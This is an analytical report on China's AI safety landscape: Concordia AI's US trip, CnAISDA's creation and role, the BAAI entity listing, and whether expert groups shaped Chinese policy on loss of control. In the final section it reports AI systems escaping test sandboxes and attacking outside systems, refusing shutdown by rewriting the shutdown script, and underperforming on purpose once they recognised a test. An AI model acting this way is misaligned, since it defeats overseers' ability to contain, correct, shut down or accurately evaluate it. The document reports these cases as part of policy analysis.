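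OpenAI had shown some interest in cooperation before the visit. On 22 September, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that an executive saw communication between the US and China as a "starting place". The staff briefing was a modest step that committed neither side, and there is no public sign that OpenAI changed any policy because of it.

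Nearly everything known about the trip comes from Tse and Ng themselves. No Concordia AI newsletter post up to 29 October mentions the trip in its title.

### "Would you slow down if we did?"

Ng said the American researchers were especially interested in whether China would consider slowing its development of advanced AI if the United States agreed to do the same, and in how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks.

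Many Americans in the field had already assumed that China would never slow down its work on AI. At a Berkeley conference in 2025, the host of The Cognitive Revolution was struck by how many discussions, some of them with technical staff at leading developers, started from that premise. Hajdari (2026) reported in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that by July 2026 employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories wanted Washington to help control the pace of AI development. These employees would have a much weaker case to put to their own managers if China refused any limit.

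Maxwell does not report what Ng told them. China's foreign ministry had rejected a global slowdown when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for one in September. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group concerned with technological competition. President Trump also attacked efforts to constrain AI, and neither the American nor the Chinese government agreed to any slowdown at the Washington summit in September.

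Beijing was answering a slightly different question from the one Ng heard, however. Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) shows that Amodei had combined his proposed slowdown with a call for the United States to curb China's AI capabilities. Any Chinese government would probably have rejected that combination, so the refusal is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to equal limits on both countries with no new restrictions on China.

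China's best models trail America's by some months, so even a pause that bound both countries equally would preserve the American lead. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. A Chinese official could hold this view and still take the dangers of AI seriously.

A pause at the frontier might set China back less than it first appears. Lee notes that Chinese industrial policy puts exceptional weight on how fast people adopt AI. The government wants adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and factories and offices could move towards those targets with existing models. Tang Jie, the co-founder of Zhipu, has also said that self-improving AI systems will require international cooperation, though he was talking about safety and did not offer to pause.

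China has rejected a slowdown on the terms prominent Americans have proposed, and nobody has publicly offered it better ones. Concordia AI can explain how Chinese experts might react to a proposal, but it can't promise what the government would do. Both sides would also need a way to check that the other had slowed down. At a meeting in Venice in 2024, scientists asked for research on this problem.

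### Why each side might distrust a go-between

Direct contact between China and the US was becoming harder in the months before the trip. Razdan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that several Chinese technology companies refused to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to the US Congress. The delegation arrived while Washington was accusing the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. When relations are this tense, an organisation that still has access to people in both countries is more useful but also attracts more suspicion.

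A Chinese official could suspect Concordia AI of spreading foreign fears about AI in China. Its early lectures by Western researchers already left it open to that charge, and in America Tse discussed a slowdown only weeks after the foreign ministry had dismissed one. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. Someone with that view may regard a warning about human extinction as a foreign preoccupation.

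Tse's career in China weakens this charge a little. He began in AI at Tsinghua and a start-up that made deep-learning hardware, and later worked with the Beijing Academy of AI on one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. His message to foreigners also differs from that of the most worried Americans, and someone trying to spread alarm would have little reason to give it. As the podcast's host summarised it, Chinese developers care less about when AGI will arrive or whether AI will trigger an intelligence explosion, and more about practical uses.

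The charge that fear of losing control of AI is only a foreign concern has become harder to defend since September 2026, when version 3.0 of an official AI safety framework explicitly added loss of control. Chinese critics can still call the fear exaggerated.

An American could suspect that Concordia AI speaks for Beijing. Tse called it "independent" on the podcast, and said in the same answer that it sits on national standards committees and advises government bodies. That work gives it more reason not to offend officials.

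Statements that Beijing would find inconvenient are the best test of this second suspicion. Xi Jinping praised open-source AI at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. On 30 September, Concordia AI published an analysis headed "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?" Concordia AI was challenging a policy that China promotes abroad, though it framed the question as one of weighing benefits against risks. Its earlier criticism of Chinese developers by name is stronger evidence of independence.

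Concordia AI's reporting on diplomacy is careful about facts but more generous in interpreting motives. *AI Safety in China #21* said that British and Chinese officials may have discussed frontier AI, but that this was unconfirmed because the Chinese summary lacked detail and Britain had not published one. It nevertheless treated a Chinese ambassador's remarks as a sign that China was open to cooperating with Britain. The remarks were weak evidence of this, since ambassadors usually say that their country is open to cooperation.

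Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from May 2026, is similarly hopeful. It called the new official dialogue a possible route to "more substantive breakthroughs", but few have followed. Organisations that work for cooperation tend to notice signs of it, whoever is in power, and this explains the tone better than instructions from Beijing would. Either explanation is a reason to discount the optimism.

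### Tse's article in *Time*

Tse's 2025 article for *Time* is the clearest case for testing Concordia AI's independence. Tse argued that Chinese leaders regard safety as a condition of moving fast, and quoted Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's comparison with a driver who needs working brakes before he can accelerate. He was answering the American claim that China's indifference to safety excuses America's own. Some of the facts he used to support his argument are much more relevant to catastrophic risk than others.

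| Tse's evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Xi chaired a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 and warned of "unprecedented" risks | Attention at the top, without showing which risks worried him most |
| The national emergency plan lists AI safety with pandemics and cyberattacks | The state expects AI emergencies, though *anquan* leaves their nature open |
| Generative AI products need a safety assessment before release | A real legal check, aimed mainly at political content |
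| Regulators removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products | Willingness to enforce rules, whatever the rules cover |
| China issued more national AI standards in half a year than in the previous three years | A busy standards system, with no breakdown by subject |
| Papers on frontier safety more than doubled in a year | More research on the relevant dangers, with the usual problems of counting papers |

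These facts show that China cares about AI safety in some sense. They are much weaker evidence that the state worries about the same dangers as Bengio or the researchers at OpenAI, because only the last row is specifically about frontier AI.

Lee offers the most useful objection, though she was not replying to Tse. She argues that the American debate weighs safety against speed, while the Chinese debate weighs control against speed, and that the immediate concern is the Party's control of information and social order. Her main evidence is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security, which included faked recordings of leaders that could spread quickly and cause unrest. He called for stronger Party leadership and better monitoring, but not slower development.

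Chen's essay fits Tse's claim that Chinese leaders treat safety as a condition of progress. Lee draws nearly the same conclusion from the essay, but about security. Tse and Lee differ over what the leaders want to keep safe. An American who doesn't know that *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security" could easily conclude from Tse's article that Beijing is more worried about runaway AI than it is.

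McGuire raises a second objection in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls, which he considers the only way to change China's calculations. Tse, by contrast, called the lack of official talks a missed opportunity. McGuire could accept all the evidence in the table and still disagree with Tse, because having domestic safety rules does not establish whether China would keep an international promise.

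Tse's claims about what companies do have held up fairly well. Thorbecke reported in December 2026 that Tencent had published an 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model, the first from a major Chinese AI company to include independent tests of frontier risks. DeepSeek had also commissioned outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. These examples are closer to the dangers the International AI Safety Report warns about than most of the evidence Tse had in 2025. Thorbecke, who calls herself a sceptic, thinks the recent trend is probably not enough but does weaken the American argument Tse attacked.

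Tse calls for change on only one side. In the opening paragraphs of his article, he criticises American policymakers and technology companies, and he blames the Biden and Trump administrations for the lack of further talks without considering what Beijing might have done differently. That focus is natural in an American magazine, but it makes the article a poor guide to why talks stalled. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each country sees the other as the problem. Two governments that both care about safety can still race if each expects the other to cheat.

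## The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, a group of Chinese scholars and scientists presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in Paris as the country's AI safety institute. China had no such institute nine months earlier, when Brian Tse asked ministers in Seoul to open their network of AI safety institutes to other testing organisations. Singer and colleagues give the fullest account of how the group did this, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese press reports and Party documents.

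### A panel in Beijing and a line from the Party

The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute surfaced in June 2024 at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), which had already co-hosted a day on AI risk in 2023 and the red-lines meeting of March 2024. During a panel on AI safety, remarks by Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who leads the Future of Life Institute, prompted several Chinese panellists to speak warmly of creating one. None of them had the power to do so, and voicing support on stage committed them to little. But BAAI is publicly funded, so they were raising the idea in a respectable Chinese setting, in front of the people they would need to persuade.

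A month later the Communist Party's Third Plenum, which set economic and social policy for the next five years, adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". This gave them a statement from the Party's leaders to quote. The leaders did not specify which dangers they meant, as is usual with *anquan*. They listed the goal among public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, while the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official from Jiangsu province went further in the *People's Daily*, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable.

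The plenum did not promise a safety institute, but it let supporters of one present the idea as a way of carrying out a Party decision. In Beijing, that is a much better position than proposing an idea that came from Britain.

### Rival bids in Beijing and Shanghai

Over the following months, several groups seemed to be competing to become China's AI safety institute. One launched in Shanghai in July 2024. The most active contender in Beijing was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had announced his "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In a September speech at the United Nations, he showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" and presented it as roughly equivalent to a safety institute.

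That name is a literal translation of the Chinese name CnAISDA uses today. Zeng may have known about an official plan or been trying to claim the role first. A website with the same Chinese name had also appeared by September, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), but it named no people or organisations. In early November, Chinese and foreign experts in Beijing said China had not yet announced its counterpart.

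Zeng also leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which works as a safety institute for the city and appears to test Chinese models. DigiChina dates its launch to September 2024. According to a description on the website of Liu Chao Lab at Beijing Normal University, the institute also aims to share its work with other provinces and amplify "China's voice" abroad.

When CnAISDA's list of members appeared, it included neither Zeng's institute, Beijing-AISI, nor the new Shanghai group. It did include the Institute of Automation, where Zeng is a professor, and CnAISDA's website featured him among its experts. Singer and colleagues think that a network spared the government from picking a winner. Zeng's case fits this explanation well, since the main institutions in both cities were given a place but none was given control.

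Foreign governments gave Beijing a reason to settle the matter. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes in San Francisco. The network had ten founding members, including Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, but not China. Some Chinese experts attended part of the meeting without formal membership. DigiChina reports several guesses about why China was not a member: that its bureaucracy had been too slow, that the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, or that Chinese officials feared they would announce an institute and then not be invited.

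Singer and colleagues conclude that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions, and that the scientists' fears about catastrophic risk mattered less. If so, the scientists succeeded because they offered the government a solution to a diplomatic problem. This would also explain why they got a body that talks to foreigners rather than one that inspects Chinese companies.

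### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris AI summit. Tsinghua's governance institute, I-AIIG, organised the event with Andrew Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. According to I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), more than 60 experts took part and over 140,000 people watched online.

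Xue Lan chaired the event and said the association was China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and would represent the Chinese side in talks with other such institutes. Tegmark, eight months after the Beijing panel, argued that powerful AI should pass safety tests before release, as drugs and nuclear plants do. Duncan Cass-Beggs, the Canadian think-tank director who had spoken in Shanghai the year before, said that the UN's role remained limited and that preventing a loss of control depends on the few countries with the most advanced technology. This was a delicate point to make to Chinese hosts because Beijing usually prefers to discuss AI governance at the UN, though CnAISDA gives it a way to talk elsewhere.

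Fu Ying, the association's best-known advocate, publicised it at another event in Paris and in an article for the *South China Morning Post*. She wrote about risks from both present and future systems, but she also defended open-source models against Yoshua Bengio's warnings. She conceded that such models may be easier to misuse but argued that their openness makes problems easier to find. China's leading developers release many of their models openly, so she was also defending national industry.

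Fu wrote that CnAISDA had "government support". Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led China's delegation to the summit, but Concordia AI noted that no government representative had publicly endorsed the association. That changed in July 2025, when Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, confirmed that the association's founders had acted "with the support of the government". He did not explain what that support was.

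### Eight members and one address

CnAISDA has eight founding members. Tsinghua, Peking University and the Institute of Automation are universities or research institutes. BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Qi Zhi Institute are state-backed laboratories. The other two, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), belong to the industry ministry. None of the eight is an AI company or a regulator. The CAC, which decides whether generative AI products may reach the public, is not a member.

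Unlike the others, CCID has done little international work on AI and nothing prominent on its dangers. It coordinates more than twenty other organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and part of its business serves the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative help or represent the "development" in the association's name.

The association's website originally named ten experts but no director. AI Frontiers lists Yao, Xue, Zeng, Zhou Bowen (director of Shanghai AI Laboratory), Wei Kai (CAICT) and Xu Wei (Yao's institute at Tsinghua) among the association's leaders. Fu Ying was its main public spokesperson in 2025, though Singer and colleagues did not find her name on the site.

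Xue Lan is the association's most direct link to the state, while Yao brought scientific prestige and Fu brought diplomatic experience. Xue advises the State Council and leads I-AIIG, where Fu is honorary dean. The foreign ministry represents China in AI talks but has little technical expertise, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) names Xue's institute among the outside bodies the ministry relies on. Xue was therefore already doing much of CnAISDA's work before it was founded.

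He has also argued for AI safety within China. In 2024 he led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good. At the end of July 2026 the *People's Daily* published an interview with him about the risks of AI and China's responsibility for governing it. The newsletter Pekingnology (2026) introduced the interview to English readers. The state press gives this kind of space to people it considers safe to quote. That status helps him reach officials and probably limits what he can tell them in public.

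In 2025 the association's address and telephone number were both at Tsinghua. It had no staff, research team or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author attended several of the Paris side events, called it "a loose network without a secretariat or executive body" and suggested that the Chinese government might not have decided what it wanted. Elmgren and Guest had treated an English-only website as a reason to doubt that Zeng's earlier network mattered inside China, and the same doubt should apply to the association, although English is a sensible choice for an organisation that mainly addresses foreigners.

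### "Safety" first in English, "development" first in Chinese

The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The official English name puts "safety" before "development", omits "research", and replaces "network" with "association".

Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. Putting development first, as the Chinese name does, is conventional in China. DigiChina points out that balancing development and security is one of Xi Jinping's central themes, so a Chinese body with only "safety" in its name would have looked stranger than one with both. The founders may also have chosen "Association" to avoid confusion with the international network of institutes.

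The founders have not used the English name consistently, however, which weakens the theory of careful messaging. I-AIIG put "Development" before "Safety" in the English headline of its report on the Paris launch, but reversed the order in the final paragraph. It put "Development" first again in an English post of March 2026. Fu's article used "Network" where the website used "Association". At least some of the variation seems to come from several people hurriedly translating the same Chinese phrase.

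### Compared with institutes elsewhere

Britain and the United States created new government bodies. Canada and France gave the task to several existing organisations, as China later did. The American entry in the table describes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the Trump administration renamed the American institute in June 2025.

| | Britain | United States | Canada and France | China |
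|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | The institute | CAISI, under voluntary agreements with companies | Existing organisations share the mandate | Individual members, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT |
| Who employs people | The institute, which began with over 100 staff and £50 million a year | The Commerce Department | Mainly the existing organisations | The eight members |
| Who speaks abroad | The institute, a founding member of the international network | CAISI's predecessor, the network's first chair | Both countries are founding members | CnAISDA claims the role; China was not a founding member |

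CnAISDA is organised like the French institute, but its subject matter is closer to that of the early British one. CnAISDA's founders included catastrophic and existential risks in their first document, while France did not mention that advanced AI might be hard to control when it announced its network in January 2025.

In the United States, employing testers inside government has not guaranteed them influence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all let CAISI evaluate their models, but it cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. The Asia Society roadmap finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both the United States and China, where the people who understand the models have little power and those in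 power can't test them.

If Shanghai AI Laboratory suspected that an unreleased DeepSeek model could help someone build a biological weapon, CnAISDA could only bring the two organisations together to discuss the problem. Paul Triolo, in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, finds little public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to demand access to the model before release, or that a bad test result would automatically affect the regulators' decision. DeepSeek also has a reason to refuse access, because the laboratory builds competing models.

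Triolo nevertheless thinks that foreigners who kept asking for China's safety institute may have been asking the wrong question. In his view, Chinese institutions divide the work. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds testing tools, while Tsinghua and Zeng's Beijing institute work out which risks to test for and what the international standards should be. He compares this with China's approach to semiconductors and quantum technology, where the state also relies on overlapping institutions.

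This fairly describes who does what and corrects the idea that China has nothing comparable to a safety institute. The association is less convincing as a substitute for one, since Triolo himself writes that China still lacks a trusted and independent national evaluator. Its specialised members can each do good work without anyone being responsible for the final judgement on a model.

### The six proposals

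At the Paris event CnAISDA's founders shared a document in English and Chinese, the *Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development*. Its six proposals are, in substance:

1. The UN should be the main forum for discussing AI governance, with safety institutes comparing risks and good practice. Countries should know what the most advanced systems can do and be able to stop the spread and operation of dangerous models.
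2. Countries should cooperate against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs.
3. Scientists and governments should agree on risks and red lines, set early-warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and spend more on safety research.
4. Research institutions, companies and governments should share information on safety standards, regulation and technology.
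5. Governments should support international research networks, joint scientific plans and an expert panel to identify and assess risks around the world.
6. Countries that lead in AI should help others to govern it, including by building platforms for safety testing.

The third proposal is the boldest, and it clearly resembles the statements that Yao and Xue had signed at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In the English version, the founders want to "set early warning thresholds" for the most dangerous systems, but the Chinese version mentions only early warning (预警) of such systems, not thresholds. Chinese companies had also left thresholds out of their own safety commitments two months earlier.

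The second proposal differs in the other direction, as its English text mentions "the manipulation of public opinion", while the Chinese text refers only to making and spreading false information. Both differences may be unintentional, but a foreign negotiator who quotes the English thresholds to a Chinese official may be citing something the official has never read about.

The first proposal is also in tension with Fu's defence of open models that same week. The Chinese text refers to the means to curb the "distribution" (分发) of dangerous models. A developer loses most of those means once it publishes a model's weights, so anyone who took the proposal seriously would have to test open models especially thoroughly before release.

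All six proposals concern cooperation between countries. CnAISDA's members did not commit to testing any particular Chinese model, publishing results or reporting a dangerous model to regulators. AI Frontiers contrasts this with what many observers had expected from the Third Plenum's decision, which was a body that would evaluate frontier models within China rather than a platform for talking to foreigners.

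### What it has done since Paris

CnAISDA's first large public event came in July 2025, when it ran the three-hour safety plenary at the World AI Conference. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Xue and a vice mayor of Shanghai. Huo, the NDRC official, cited Shanghai AI Laboratory's "45-degree law" as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety.

The most significant remarks probably came from Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, who warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Yao had been giving such warnings for years, but CAICT is closer to where China writes its rules. CAICT also presented the revised company commitments at the plenary. According to AI Frontiers, CnAISDA's panels at the conference covered technical verification and the risks of many agents interacting, ideas that were probably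 new to much of the audience.

The association was much less visible in the following months. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), by the American think tank IAPS, reports that the Chinese delegation at the February 2026 summit was smaller than in Paris and made fewer announcements. It also notes that the summit coincided with the Chinese New Year. A vice minister of science and technology spoke for China, and I-AIIG (2026) described attending the working groups and side events under its own name. In March, experts from CnAISDA joined I-AIIG's meeting at Tsinghua with the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues. I-AIIG reports that the visitors presented research on international agreements about extreme AI risks and on ways to check that countries comply.

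CnAISDA was still active in July 2026, when it organised a closed evening meeting on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure at the World AI Conference. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports more than 70 participants, including science officials from foreign embassies and members of delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India.

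Yao opened the meeting by naming three dangers, which were misuse, loss of control over systems that work for long periods, and "cognitive erosion". He then described his Tsinghua team's progress in automating the evaluation of frontier models. Xu Wei spoke about safety benchmarks, and a researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for grading how mature an organisation's safety work is. Participants also discussed what role AI safety research institutions should have. CnAISDA had not settled this question for itself after 17 months.

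The closed-door evening meeting was less visible than a plenary, but it may have been more useful, since foreign officials can ask blunter questions when nobody is filming. The choice of speakers is also encouraging, because they talked mostly about testing methods, whereas most of the Chinese speakers in Paris had talked about legislation, industry and the future of AI. However, the work they presented belonged to Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the published account does not credit CnAISDA with any test of its own.

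CnAISDA has no confirmed part in the official talks between China and the United States. *Urgent* (2026), state news agency Xinhua's announcement of the dialogue and incident channel in September, does not name the institutions that will run either. Asia Society thinks the talks could force China to concentrate testing in a smaller group of CnAISDA's members and give that group real authority, which it would welcome. It also suggests watching whether Zeng Yi joins the Chinese team. Both ideas are sensible, but they describe what the association might become if the government decides to use it.

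### Has the World AI Cooperation Organization replaced it?

Some observers did not expect CnAISDA to last much beyond its first year. In September 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the newly proposed World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) would replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. On this view, the CAC would keep control of domestic rules, and WAICO would represent China and its allies abroad.

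The prediction was reasonable when WAICO was little more than a name, but it looks weaker now that the organisation exists. WAICO has no major Western democracy among its 29 founders, and its first programme is devoted to access to AI, so it can't easily stand in for a safety institute in talks with Britain or the United States.

CnAISDA held its evening meeting two days after the 29 countries signed. An account of the meeting published the following week still describes CnAISDA as "representing China" in exchanges with safety institutes around the world. If Beijing had meant to give this role to WAICO, July 2026 would have been the obvious time to do it.

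The prediction was more accurate about political attention. Xi promoted WAICO himself and opened the conference at which China founded it, while CnAISDA has had only an official from the planning agency. An ambitious Chinese official with an idea for international AI cooperation would now probably take it to WAICO, because it has the president's backing. If WAICO begins to write standards for testing models, its work will overlap with CnAISDA's, and CnAISDA would struggle to compete with an intergovernmental body.

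### The American restriction on BAAI

In March 2025, a month after the Paris launch, the US Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List. The list restricts trade with foreign organisations that Washington considers a threat, and the usual reason for a listing is a connection with foreign military activity. Organisations under American jurisdiction may not trade with BAAI or transfer technology to it. (Asia Society attributes the listing to the Biden administration, but Biden had left office in January.)

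AI Frontiers explains that the listing still allows Americans to have non-commercial contact with BAAI, but that the limits are unclear in a technical field such as AI. An American researcher could presumably still give a lecture at BAAI's conference. If her hosts then asked her to share a tool for testing models, or to help them find out why a safeguard had failed, her employer's lawyers would have to decide whether her help counted as a transfer of technology. Many employers would prefer that she not attend, to avoid that question.

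This uncertainty especially harms organisations that convene international discussions. BAAI drew people to Beijing because a Chinese audience could hear Western scientists there and Chinese scientists could respond, as they did at the 2024 panel. It can still attract a large audience without Americans, but the discussion would do less to connect the two countries' researchers. The joint testing that CnAISDA's founders want with foreign institutes is even harder, because testers need to exchange software, data and sometimes access to models.

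CnAISDA's loose structure limits the damage from BAAI's listing. An American nervous about BAAI can write to Tsinghua instead, and people from American delegations attended the association's meeting in July 2026 although it still named BAAI as a founder. Other governments have their own contacts. Singapore has worked with BAAI on attacking models to find their weaknesses, and Britain's institute has approached Chinese organisations. But Asia Society writes that American officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community. Their reluctance began before the listing.

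When Graylin asked people in Shanghai what China wanted from Washington, they most often asked for Chinese organisations to be removed from lists like this one, which they described as an easy gesture of good faith. He proposes a conditional trial with a few non-sensitive companies, which the United States could reverse. Critics reply that delisting trades real technical capability for goodwill. That objection is hard to dismiss in the case of BAAI, which trains large models as well as hosting the safety conference.

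## Whether these organisations have changed Chinese policy

Chinese state documents now describe the danger of losing control of AI in language similar to that of the scientists' statements of 2023 and 2024. It is hard to establish whether the people who convened those scientists influenced this language. They met officials, joined committees and published drafts, but so did many others. By 2026 officials could also have learned of the danger from news reports about AI systems that had broken out of their developers' test environments.

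### What would show influence

A convincing case that one of these organisations changed Chinese policy would show that an idea came up at a meeting it convened before appearing in a state text, and that some of the people at the meeting helped write the text or advised those who did. It would also show that no simpler explanation, such as a copied foreign rule or a frightening accident, accounts for the change equally well.

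Finding the principle of human control over AI in Chinese policy would not show that these organisations influenced it, because a ministry's expert committee had already adopted the principle in 2021 and hardly anyone argues against it. A rule that developers must test every model against a fixed early-warning threshold, and stop work on any that crosses a red line, would be far better evidence, because officials are unlikely to arrive at the same mechanism by chance. It would also cost companies money, unlike a warning added to a policy document.

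The test can miss real influence. Xue Lan advises the State Council, and a remark he made there in private would leave no public record. If the evidence does not meet the test, influence is unproven but still possible.

### Three years of official texts

In July 2024, the Third Plenum called for an AI safety supervision system. An expert interviewed by China Media Project said this was the first time such a high-level document had referred directly to AI safety in the sense of public safety rather than content.

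The standards committee TC260 supplied more detail in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has published in a new version every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. Geopolitechs calls the first version a "toolbox" rather than a new hard law, and the later versions are not binding either. The table shows how these frameworks and the other main texts treat loss of control. It draws partly on a chronology in Reuters' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

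| Date | Text | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control |
| April 2025 | Xi's remarks at a Politburo study session | A call for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | A sudden "leap" in intelligence as the possible start of this process, and a principle of "preventing loss of control" |
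| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents from the CAC and other bodies | "Operational loss of control" as a security risk; users keep the final say over an agent's decisions |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference | A call to keep refining measures against loss of control |
| 1 September 2026 | CAC press conference | "Extreme" loss of control as a risk that has begun to appear |
| 14 September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | A warning that self-improving AI might develop beyond human foresight and control |

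Loss of control was therefore in the framework from the start, but the danger later came to seem closer. In 2024 TC260 wrote only that it could not rule out such a future. Two years later, Wang Lihong of the CAC told reporters that several technology giants had recently disclosed incidents in which their models got out of control. She said that in safety tests, agents had escaped their sandboxes (sealed test environments) and attacked real systems outside. Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) lists all five groups of risks she described.

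Wang also raised biology, but more mildly, saying that AI lowers the barrier to entry in fields such as biology and genetics and might lead to breaches of research ethics. She did not mention weapons, and she listed this risk between illegal online content and lost jobs. Concordia AI headlined its brief on the regulator's warnings "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks", which is accurate but could lead a foreign reader to expect a warning about bioterrorism.

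An earlier white paper on arms control, published by the State Council's information office in November 2025, was more direct about chemistry and described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* described this as the first such statement in a policy document issued directly by the central government, but noted that the sections on nuclear, biological and cyber threats did not mention AI. China had recently co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the international chemical weapons watchdog, so the drafters may have included the statement only to publicise the workshop.

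The most detailed text is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). It describes models that refused to shut down and rewrote the shutdown script, and models that deliberately performed worse once they recognised they were being tested. It also proposes studying common norms for responding to "catastrophic risks" from AI. Yet in the same opening passage TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority".

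### Where the wording came from

The first framework is the most interesting case because TC260 published it before the incidents that made the subject unavoidable. Six months earlier, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing had signed red lines against AI that copies itself without approval or unduly increases its own power, and then presented them to senior Chinese officials in person. Framework 1.0 includes both ideas in a single sentence. The timing is consistent with influence, and the ideas had an obvious way to reach the government.

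The rest of the case is weaker. The officials at the Beijing meeting have not been named, and it is not publicly known who wrote that sentence in the framework. The official announcement of version 2.0 credits CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, and otherwise mentions only unnamed institutes and companies. Self-replication and power-seeking had also been standard subjects in Western writing on AI risk for years, and Gao Wen had discussed similar subjects in Chinese in 2021. The framework's scenario of AI becoming self-aware is not in the red lines, which suggests that the drafters also used other sources. The dialogues may well have contributed to Framework 1.0, but the drafters could have written the same sentence without them.

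"Early warning" looks at first like better evidence of influence. Yoshua Bengio called for it at Concordia AI's forum in July 2024. That September, scientists meeting in Venice proposed early-warning thresholds below each red line, and the founders of the China AI Safety and Development Association took up the subject in February 2025. Xi asked for early warning two months later. According to MIRI's translation, he listed laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response in his July 2026 speech. TC260 repeated the list almost word for word that September.

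But Chinese officials already used this vocabulary. China's 2007 law on emergencies has a chapter on monitoring and early warning, and the state uses the same terms for floods and epidemics. The simplest explanation for the wording of Framework 3.0 is that TC260 copied Xi. The scientists' own contribution was the threshold. TC260's statement of principles calls for early warning but sets no threshold, and neither does the 2024 safety pledge by Chinese companies.

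A closer link between experts and the regulator is the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. In November 2025 an expert group led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, with about 40 contributors, published a report there on governing the most capable AI. They proposed cross-border early warning and emergency procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and halting model deployment. Concordia AI suggested at the time that the report could shape the regulator's views. Ten months after the report, TC260, under the CAC's guidance, published its call for common norms on catastrophic risk.

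Some of the borrowing may have gone the other way. The group wrote of risks to "human survival and development", and an expert commentary on the CAC's own website used nearly the same phrase to explain Framework 2.0. Concordia AI noted that official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI. It concluded that experts, not yet top political leaders, were mainly driving the discussion of frontier risk there.

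### Zhou Bowen's working group

The people appointed to policy roles are better evidence of these organisations' influence than the wording of policy documents. On 20 March 2026 TC260 set up WG9, a working group devoted to AI safety. The committee had previously handled most AI safety work in a group that also covered subjects such as quantum computing. WG9's chair, Zhou Bowen, directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, which wrote a risk framework with Concordia AI in 2025. One of its four vice-chairs, Wei Kai of CAICT, spoke at Concordia AI's forum in 2024 and signed the scientists' Shanghai statement in 2025. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

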